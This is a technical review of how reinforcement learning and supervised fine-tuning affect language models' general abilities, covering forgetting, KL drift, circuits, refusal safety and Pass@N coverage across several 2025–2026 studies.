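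| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on "thinking" solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT on shorter solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is the average of four test scores. (The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

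The SFT losses were substantial. Accuracy at following instructions fell from 69% to about 42% after SFT on either set of solutions, but was 70% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, both SFT models dropped from 30% to between 22% and 24%, while reinforcement learning raised the score to 41%, although none of this training included programming.

Some of the damage from SFT may have been to how the model answers more than to what it knows. On the test of spotting made-up facts, the SFT models scored 2% and 3%, down from 36%. A model that had only forgotten the facts could score far higher by guessing, so these models were probably not answering in the expected form. Similarly, in one published example, the SFT model was asked to write a resignation email and filled its response with "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if working through a long mathematical solution. Such habits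 are no better for the user than lost knowledge, but they may be easier to correct.

Nearly 90% of the relative gain from reinforcement learning on non-reasoning tasks came from one test, where the score rose from 10% to 28%. A planning test accounts for a similar share of the gain on other reasoning tasks. The base model scored 11% on that test, and both SFT models improved on it slightly more than the reinforcement learning model did. A base model that scores so low on multiple-choice questions is probably struggling with the format. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning did no harm than that training on mathematics makes a model better in general.

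The index can also be misleading. SFT on the shorter solutions scored −250 on non-reasoning tasks, against −41 for SFT on the "thinking" solutions, even though training on the shorter solutions lost fewer points. Its score was worse because the index divides the loss by the improvement in mathematics, which was very small in its case.

The two methods made about the same number of updates, but the learning rate for SFT was 50 times higher. SFT might have done less damage with a lower learning rate. A longer run might also have done less damage, since *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* finds that performance in other domains can dip early in training and then recover.

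### Why the credit moved to on-policy data

In 2025, Huan and colleagues framed their result as a contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). By 2026, after further ablations, they concluded that the key to transfer was on-policy fine-tuning, whether the training was reinforcement learning or supervised. If that is right, SFT on the model's own correct answers should cause little loss of general ability.

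Their measurements of drift fit this explanation. They used KL divergence to compare the trained models' output probabilities with the base model's. After SFT on the shorter solutions, the divergence was 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on instruction-following prompts. Although the model was trained only on mathematics, its output on ordinary instructions shifted about three quarters as much as its output on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.084 and 0.019, so the change was smaller and more confined to mathematics.

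Shifts in the model's internal activations tracked the loss of general ability less closely. The researchers reduced these activations to two main directions and measured how far their center moved during training. On non-reasoning tasks, it moved 36.9 units with reinforcement learning and 38.2 with SFT on the "thinking" solutions, but scores rose with reinforcement learning and fell by more than half with SFT.

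### RL's Razor

Most tasks have many equally good solutions, so two models can both get every question right and still write very different answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that on-policy training, which trains a model on its own text, tends to find a solution close to the base model in KL divergence, and that a model that stays close forgets less.

In a small test case built to study this, a network sees a handwritten digit and only has to say whether it is even or odd, by naming any digit of the right kind. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

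Suppose the untrained network answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 8 with 19%, 0 with 1%, and some odd digit with 20%. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and rewards the even ones. If it removed the odd answers and kept the rest in proportion, the network would answer 4 with a probability of 75%, 8 with about 24%, and 0 with about 1%. That network is always right, and its KL divergence from the original is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Suppose instead that an SFT dataset labels every even picture "0". A network that learns this is also always right, but its divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6, about 20 times as large.

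Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtering is the best possible in one respect. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the one left after discarding the base model's wrong answers has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. They then prove that, under certain conditions, training with a policy gradient (the family of methods that includes GRPO) ends at

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

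where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of models that always earn the reward, and $\Pi$ is the set of models that training can reach. No KL penalty is needed for this. The preference for nearby solutions comes from the sampling, because the model can only reinforce an answer that it already gives some of the time.

The proof assumes a right-or-wrong reward and a conveniently shaped set $\Pi$, and the second assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for a large neural network. The first matters for forecasting because, under a reward for squared error, a single number has the highest expected reward for each prompt, which leaves fewer equally good answers. A model that reasons before it answers can still reach that number in many ways, so the argument may apply to the reasoning, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

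### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They then gave each trained version six unrelated tests, including ones of general knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

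A weak learning setting can make either method look harmless because the model has learned little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-off between the new task and the old ones. Scores on the old tasks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill. Improving the new skill with SFT consistently lowered those scores, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss.

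The digit network allowed a more exact test because the researchers could train it to completion many times. They first trained it on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. A simple curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The results from reinforcement learning and from SFT on two arbitrary sets of labels all fell on this curve. In the language models, the equivalent figure was 71%.

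Other explanations did worse on the digit network:

| Measure of change during training | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by the base model's outputs | 96% |
| KL divergence, weighted by the trained model's outputs | 93% |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 80% |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 34% to 58% |
| Change in the internal activations (two measures) | 52% to 55% |

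The measure in the first row is the best predictor. The proof uses the one in the second row, but the gap between them is small. Both are computed on prompts from the new task, so a developer could track the risk of forgetting during training without testing every skill the model might lose.

A third factor could still cause both the drift and the forgetting, but two further experiments make that less likely. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of perfectly accurate labels closest to the original network and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. They also ran SFT on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and this matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. In both cases, SFT did little or no harm when its examples were close to what the model would have written anyway.

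How improbable SFT examples are to the model probably does not fully explain how much damage they do. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, reports only a weak correlation between how improbable a teacher's text was and how much a model deteriorated after learning from it. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than its chat responses, although the numbers were harder for the student to predict. This is mildly encouraging for developers whose SFT examples contain only numbers, but CastFlow and Time-R1 also train the model to imitate pages of another model's reasoning, which is closer to the chat text.

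### The control that separates the data from the loss

GRPO differs from SFT in training on the model's own answers and in learning from wrong ones, and either difference could explain why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
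| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SFT | An outside source | No | High |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | High |

1–0 Reinforce, which behaved much like GRPO, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct outside answer to a wrong one, and it behaved much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two on-policy methods, also reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a much smaller KL divergence.

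SFT and 1–0 Reinforce are the most informative pair to compare, because both only raise the probability of correct answers but differ in where those answers come from. SimPO is a less exact control because its loss has a different form. The comparison covers only one task and a 3-billion-parameter model, but its result agrees with what Huan and colleagues found. For numerical tasks, this implies that training a small model on the most accurate of its own forecasts should put general ability at less risk than training it on forecasts from a larger model, even with an ordinary SFT loss.

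Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large change on the new task disrupts old skills. They also did not test the largest models, or reinforcement learning that reuses old rollouts, as many real training systems do.

### What happens to the model's circuits

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They again used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions, and focused on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behavior.

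To find the circuit for chemistry questions, they paired each question with an altered version, such as one with a different molecule or with the answer options rearranged. They then replaced some heads' outputs with those heads' outputs on the altered version, and searched for a small set of heads that was enough to change the answer. In the base model, the search found 297 heads, about 52% of the total.

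Repeating the search after training showed that the SFT model's circuit had shrunk to about 265 heads and included 52% of the heads in the original circuit. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original ones. The reinforcement learning model also did better than the SFT model on tests of earlier abilities.

Most of this overlap would be expected by chance. The SFT circuit contains 46% of all heads, so a random selection of the same size would include about 46% of the original circuit, only slightly less than the observed 52%. For reinforcement learning, chance would give 51%, compared with the observed 68%. Either SFT reorganized the circuit almost completely, or the search is noisy and picks somewhat different heads each time. Running the search twice on the same unchanged model and comparing the results would help to decide between these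 explanations.

The order of training also matters for interpreting the result, because the reinforcement learning model was trained from the SFT model rather than the base model. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, the SFT model kept 63.5% of the original circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. The reinforcement learning model kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. Reinforcement learning may therefore have restored some of what SFT had disrupted, which would support the usual practice of SFT followed by RLVR.

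Reinforcement learning adapted more slowly than supervised training and sometimes improved less on the science questions. A model that learns less is expected to forget less, so Rojas Nunez and colleagues also compared models at similar levels of new skill. Below 50% accuracy on the new task, the two methods preserved the circuit about equally well. At the highest accuracy, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of it.

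One finding conflicts with *RL's Razor*, because the reinforcement learning model had a larger KL divergence from the base model than the SFT model did but forgot less. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting, and that a model can change its outputs while keeping many of the internal mechanisms that produce them. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because they describe measuring the divergence on the older tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Results from a single 3-billion-parameter model are also not enough to settle which measure developers should trust, and the circuit studied was the one for chemistry questions, not for the abilities that the model forgot.

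### Whether safety survives

Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested this with about 1,400 prompts from five collections, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other harmful requests. One automatic grader scored each response for harm from 0 to 4, and another judged whether it was harmful.

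The study compared eight models with their starting versions: six trained with RLVR on mathematics or programming, and two trained with SFT on reasoning. RLVR barely changed the average harm score (−0.02) and lowered the share of harmful responses by 3 percentage points. SFT raised the score by 0.83 and the share by 25 points.

The average for RLVR hides differences among the models. The table gives the share of harmful responses on the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

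| Starting model | Before | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics) and 14.9% (programming) | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

On this collection, the improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses most of the time before RLVR. The other four RLVR models all got slightly worse. The largest increase was in the model that started out safest, whose share of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, too much to be explained by chance. On the four smaller collections, that model's share changed by 2.5 points or less. The safety score in *Tulu 3* also fell slightly during RLVR. The evidence therefore supports a small effect of RLVR on safety, clearly smaller than the effect in the two SFT models.

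The comparison includes only two SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1. Both are public models built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, but their developers used their own data and settings. One had nearly twice the harm rate of the other, so these choices evidently matter a great deal. All the models in the comparison belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and no person checked the graders' overall verdicts.

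Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why RLVR should be safe. They treat each response as following one of several paths, and show that training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each path by a weight $w = \exp(g/\beta)$, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $g$ is the path's chance of success and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $s$ is the path's chance of being safe, the change in safety satisfies

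$$|\Delta_{\text{safety}}| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. If success at the task is independent of safety, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

When the two are related, the theory gives only a worst-case limit, which can be too loose to be useful. For example, with a very weak KL penalty, training ends up keeping only the successful paths. If half of the starting model's responses follow paths that always succeed and half follow paths that always fail, the limit allows safety to change by up to 100 percentage points.

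The theory also treats every prompt separately. A request for help with a crime earns no reward in mathematics training, so all its paths get the same weight and the response should not change. But a real model uses the same parameters to answer both kinds of prompt, so an update made for a mathematics problem can change how the model responds to the request.

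## The view that reinforcement learning also narrows a model

Researchers who doubt that reinforcement learning preserves general ability mostly accept that SFT does more damage. But they argue that SFT is too weak a standard, and that the trained model should be compared with its own base model. That comparison shows losses on tasks outside the training domain. It also shows that when both models are given many attempts, the trained model can solve fewer problems than the base model, even in the training domain.

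### Gains that stop at the edge of the training domain

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 14 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. Most had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or both. The 16 benchmarks covered those two domains and "general reasoning", which includes medical, legal and financial questions. On average, accuracy rose by 3.57 percentage points in a model's training domains and fell by 1.48 points elsewhere.

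The averages combine very different results. Outside the training domains, one model lost 28 points and another gained 46. Without the second model, the average change would be about −5. Six of the 14 models also got worse in their own domain, one by 26 points, so poor training may explain some of the losses. Other scores are too low to show whether ability changed. A finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so both versions probably failed to answer in the expected form.

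Hu and colleagues removed most of these differences by running GRPO three times from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, each time on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, programming or general reasoning). Training on mathematics or programming significantly improved the model in that domain and significantly lowered its accuracy on the other two domains combined. The mathematics model got better at programming, so the drop came from general reasoning. The model trained on general reasoning improved at mathematics but got worse at general reasoning.

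Hu and colleagues think that mathematics and programming help each other because both follow strict logical steps, whereas legal and medical questions have no common template. Forecasting is hard to place in this scheme because it combines arithmetic with judgment about noisy evidence. The experiment had no SFT run for comparison, and its starting model had already been through SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1. It therefore shows that RLVR can narrow a model, but not whether SFT on the same problems would have done more or less damage.

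### Five tasks in a row

Forgetting that looks mild after one round of training may still build up over several. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, visual mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is by using datasets older than the model, which may already have been in its training data. Their five datasets appeared between May and October 2025.

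The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Each task, right after training on it | All five tasks, at the end | 11 outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

The model has no chance to forget the last task, so the whole drop comes from the first four. Average scores on those tasks fell by 13.6 points under GRPO, 17.7 under GSPO and 28.1 under SFT. By the end, the GRPO model scored 15% on navigation, below its 21% before any training. Models with 2 and 8 billion parameters also forgot under GRPO, and again less than under SFT.

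The study's results therefore support the ranking from the previous section, but they also show that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting. GSPO led to more learning than SFT and less forgetting, so the ranking can't be explained by less learning. The effect on outside benchmarks can also be uneven. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on one test of visual mathematics from 57% to 65%, but lowered its score on questions about everyday scenes from 68% to 48%.

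Adding a KL penalty to GRPO gave no consistent protection. Final accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model and fell from 44.3% to 42.3% in the 2-billion-parameter one. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual penalty measures drift on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on drift on prompts from the old one. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task satisfies

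$$|\Delta_{\text{old}}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The limit is loose. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 per token, it still allows a loss of 71% of the reward range. But it does explain how a model can stay close to its starting point on new prompts and drift on old ones, which is a gap in the case that *RL's Razor* makes for measuring drift on the new task.

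### The same mathematics problems, two different models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models from different families, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same mathematics problems. Each model had 200 steps of GRPO on about 48,000 problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. They then gave both models 14 tests outside mathematics. On eight, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows a selection.

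| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Common sense about time | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Calling software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
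| Spotting made-up facts | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |
| Handling harmful requests | 74.0% → 66.3% | 77.1% → 75.9% |

Qwen got worse on six of the 14 tests and Gemma on ten. Besides coming from a different family, Gemma could already hold a conversation and follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Gemma therefore had more ability to lose on some tests. Qwen could gain more just by learning to answer in the right format, which may explain its large improvement on questions about a passage.

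The result for instruction following is a problem for the more optimistic view. Huan and colleagues had trained the same Qwen model, using almost the same problems and the same algorithm, and found that its accuracy at following instructions stayed at about 70%. In the new experiment, it fell by almost seven points. Evidently, the details of a training run or a test can determine whether reinforcement learning appears to preserve this skill.

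Two of Qwen's mistakes illustrate these losses. One prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The base model made a single correct call to a tool that looks them up. After training, the model made the same call, then asked for the tool's output, wrote both sides of an imagined exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. In the other case, a text stated that *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846. The base model correctly rejected the claim that the magazine *First for Women* had started earlier, but the trained model accepted it. The tool error is a bad habit that a developer could probably train away, while the magazine error looks more like a loss of judgment.

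Training Qwen on 5,000 programming problems as well as the mathematics improved its programming and planning further, but its scores for tool calls and instruction following fell slightly further too. Such losses are hard to predict from the training curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

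They also ran SFT on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 outside tests, and Gemma got worse on all of them. This comparison overstates the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. The learning rate for SFT was 50 times higher than for reinforcement learning, as in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Both SFT models scored zero on the science-knowledge test, where a limit of 4,096 tokens may have cut off their long reasoning before they reached an answer. SFT also raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME from 14% to 63%, compared with 33% for reinforcement learning. No one knows how much general ability Qwen would have lost if reinforcement learning had improved its mathematics as much.

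### Fewer strategies for each question

Cheng and colleagues suspected that training had changed which strategies Qwen tends to use. To check, they took 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming and collected 16 answers to each from Qwen before training and 16 after. A language model described the strategy behind each answer, then grouped the descriptions with no information about which version of Qwen had produced the answer or whether it was right.

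After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a difference too large to attribute to chance. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Before training, eight of 16 answers searched a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two used a third approach. Afterwards, all 16 searched a sorted list. That method is usually much faster than comparing every pair, so a drop in the number of strategies can also reflect a shift to better ones.

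However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples about 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 base answers would therefore also contain some strategies missing from the first, and interpreting the 12.7% requires comparing it with the share of answers in that second batch that use them.

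### How mathematics training can harm an unrelated task

To explain these shifts, Cheng and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of how a language model answers. Given a prompt $x$, it chooses a strategy $z$ from a fixed list and then writes an answer $y$ with it:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\;\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Training favors strategies that produce right answers to the training problems. Prompts share features, so a preference learned on one prompt carries over to similar ones. If $x'$ is a prompt from outside the training data and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training problems, then after training for a time $t$,

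$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $c_i$ measures how much the features of $x'$ overlap with those of $x_i$. If they don't overlap, $c_i$ is 0 and the training problem $x_i$ has no effect.

Suppose a model is trained on one mathematics problem and has two strategies, working at length and answering directly. Before training, it works at length 40% of the time and answers directly 60% of the time, both on this problem and on an outside task. Training raises working at length on the problem to 90%, 2.25 times its old share, and cuts direct answers to 10%, a sixth of their old share. With an overlap of 0.5, the shares on the outside task are multiplied by the square roots of those factors, 1.5 and about 0.41. After the shares are rescaled to total 100%, the model works at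 length on the outside task 71% of the time and answers directly 29% of the time.

If the outside task is a planning puzzle that benefits from long working, the model's chance of choosing a suitable strategy rises from 40% to 71%. If it is a tool call that requires one short, exact line, that chance falls from 60% to 29%, even though no training example involved tools. The same training can therefore help one task and hurt another, and it can affect two models differently because they start with different preferences and differ in which prompts they treat as similar.

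If training continues to its limit with a very weak KL penalty, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from the training problems on the outside task, in the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model. *RL's Razor* describes the same kind of filtering. Cheng and colleagues add that staying close to the base model doesn't help a task whose only workable strategies were filtered out.

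SFT is more likely to narrow a model because it reinforces only the strategies that the teacher demonstrates. Suppose algebra, trial and error, and systematic search all solve the training problems, but the teacher always uses algebra. Reinforcement learning keeps all three strategies, while SFT in the limit keeps only algebra, so only SFT harms performance on other tasks that need systematic search. A teacher whose strategies resemble the student's should do less harm, which is consistent with Gemma losing more general ability after it was trained to imitate a Qwen model.

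In this theory, reinforcement learning has its advantage only if there is a KL penalty, however weak. Cheng and colleagues note that without one, the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. Many developers, including CastFlow's, set the penalty to zero, so the theory predicts less protection for their models. The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot represent a model that learns a new one. It agrees with the direction of the experimental results but does not predict their size.

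### How average accuracy can rise while coverage falls

The same shift in preferences can also change a model's coverage. If $R(x)$ is the chance that a single attempt solves problem $x$, the share of problems solved at least once in $N$ attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}N=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-R(x))^N\right]$$

A base model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time. After training, it might solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other.

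| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is clearly better for a user who asks once. With two attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 16 it solves nearly every problem, while the trained model still solves only half.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points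 at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' reasoning was already fairly probable under the base models. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and that current methods do not add new ones. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, did expand the range of problems that a model could solve. On this measure SFT does better than RL, the reverse of the usual ranking, because the outside text that puts old skills at risk can also teach the model new ones.

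### Lucky guesses

Coverage can overstate what a base model knows. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a test with four options per question, random guessing would cover 99% of the questions in 16 attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Qwen's coverage of a graduate-level science test with four options fell from 100% to 97.5% after training on mathematics. The drop may only mean that the trained model kept choosing the same wrong letter.

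Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. The base model answered 25 such questions from a grade-school set correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The same was true of five out of six problems from the 2024 AIME. They also saw base models overtake trained ones in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests and is unlikely to do so by luck.

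Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain several times. The base model caught up with more attempts on the ordinary measure, as usual, but the RLVR model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

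They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of a model's rollouts reason soundly. The average reward is then 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. In a large group, GRPO gives a sound rollout an average advantage of about +1.0 and a flawed one about −0.43, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This works only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. Late in their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

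The reply weakens but does not refute the claim that base models can already do everything trained models can. The gap was less apparent on two easier tests, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. The judge is a language model that can make mistakes, and a judge that looks for complete reasoning might mark down a base model's valid solutions if they skip steps. Wen and colleagues checked only some of the judge's verdicts by hand.

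Coverage means something different for forecasts, because a model that guesses widely enough will eventually land near any outcome, and nobody can pick out the best guess until the outcome is known. In the earlier tests on tables, GenRe²'s starting model overtook the trained one when given enough attempts. Training had made the guesses less varied, a loss that matters mainly for estimating uncertainty.

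### Problems lost and problems gained

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage with 1,024 attempts per problem. The table shows Qwen before and after training on mathematics alone.

| Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
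| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Average accuracy rose on all five tests, but coverage fell on two and rose on three. The base model also needed many attempts to catch up, and on the 2024 AIME it was still behind after 256 attempts.

The two AIME results are less informative than they look, because each shift comes from only two of an exam's 30 problems. On the 2024 exam, the base model solved one of those problems three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved neither. Repeating the sampling could easily change results this close to zero.

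BoxNet is a stronger example of growth in coverage. The base model rarely solved these puzzles, so coverage had far more room to rise than to fall. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 1% barely affects average accuracy, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 23% to 92%. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to the training, BoxNet coverage reached 67%. Gemma's coverage of the puzzles also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its single-attempt accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

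This growth in coverage doesn't require new strategies, since making a rare strategy more common also raises coverage. In the theory, coverage at $N$ attempts depends mainly on problems with a success rate near $1/N$, so it rises if training makes the strategies those problems need more common and falls if training suppresses those strategies.

Some losses are too large to attribute to rare luck. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs first sorted the list to save time. After training on mathematics and programming together, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On a problem about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 74. Overall, the trained model solved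 12 problems that the base model had not, and failed to solve 22 that the base model had.

A model that never solves a problem may have lost the method, or it may still have the method but never start using it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes these cases by writing the opening of a particular approach and having the model continue from there. If the model can finish the solution, it still has the skill, and a better prompt might bring it out.

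### Why easy problems get most of the benefit

A model that stays close to its base model should forget little, but it may also struggle to learn anything truly new. In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argued in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that this trade-off explains much of the disagreement about coverage. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first.

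One demonstration of this narrowing used a small network that classifies images such as handwritten digits. Some classes were much more common than others in its original training data. With ten classes, the setting used would make the most common class appear about 16 times as often as the rarest. When the network was then trained with GRPO on mostly common classes or an even mix, its coverage shrank. A network that started GRPO from random parameters lost no coverage. Training on rare classes raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones.

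To see whether language models behave similarly, Nguyen and colleagues asked how well a straight-line approximation around the base model describes the trained one:

$$z_{\text{lin}}(x)=z_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $z$ is the scores that the model turns into token probabilities, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the base and trained models. If the approximation is good, training has mostly reweighted features that the base model already had. The KL divergence between the trained model and its approximation was 0.04 to 0.13 for four RLVR models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two SFT models. These public models differ in their data and amount of training, so the gap isn't due to the method alone.

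Nguyen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on easy problems, hard problems or the full set, after removing problems that the model never learned to solve. The table gives coverage at 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
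| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems reduced coverage on every test. Training on hard problems roughly preserved it, and the gains of 1.1 and 0.2 points are too small to show an increase. The clearer evidence comes from extending the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, during which the model solved more and more of the problems that the base model had never solved. Overall coverage still fell because the model forgot how to solve easier ones. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore show a decline while the model is learning to solve new ones.

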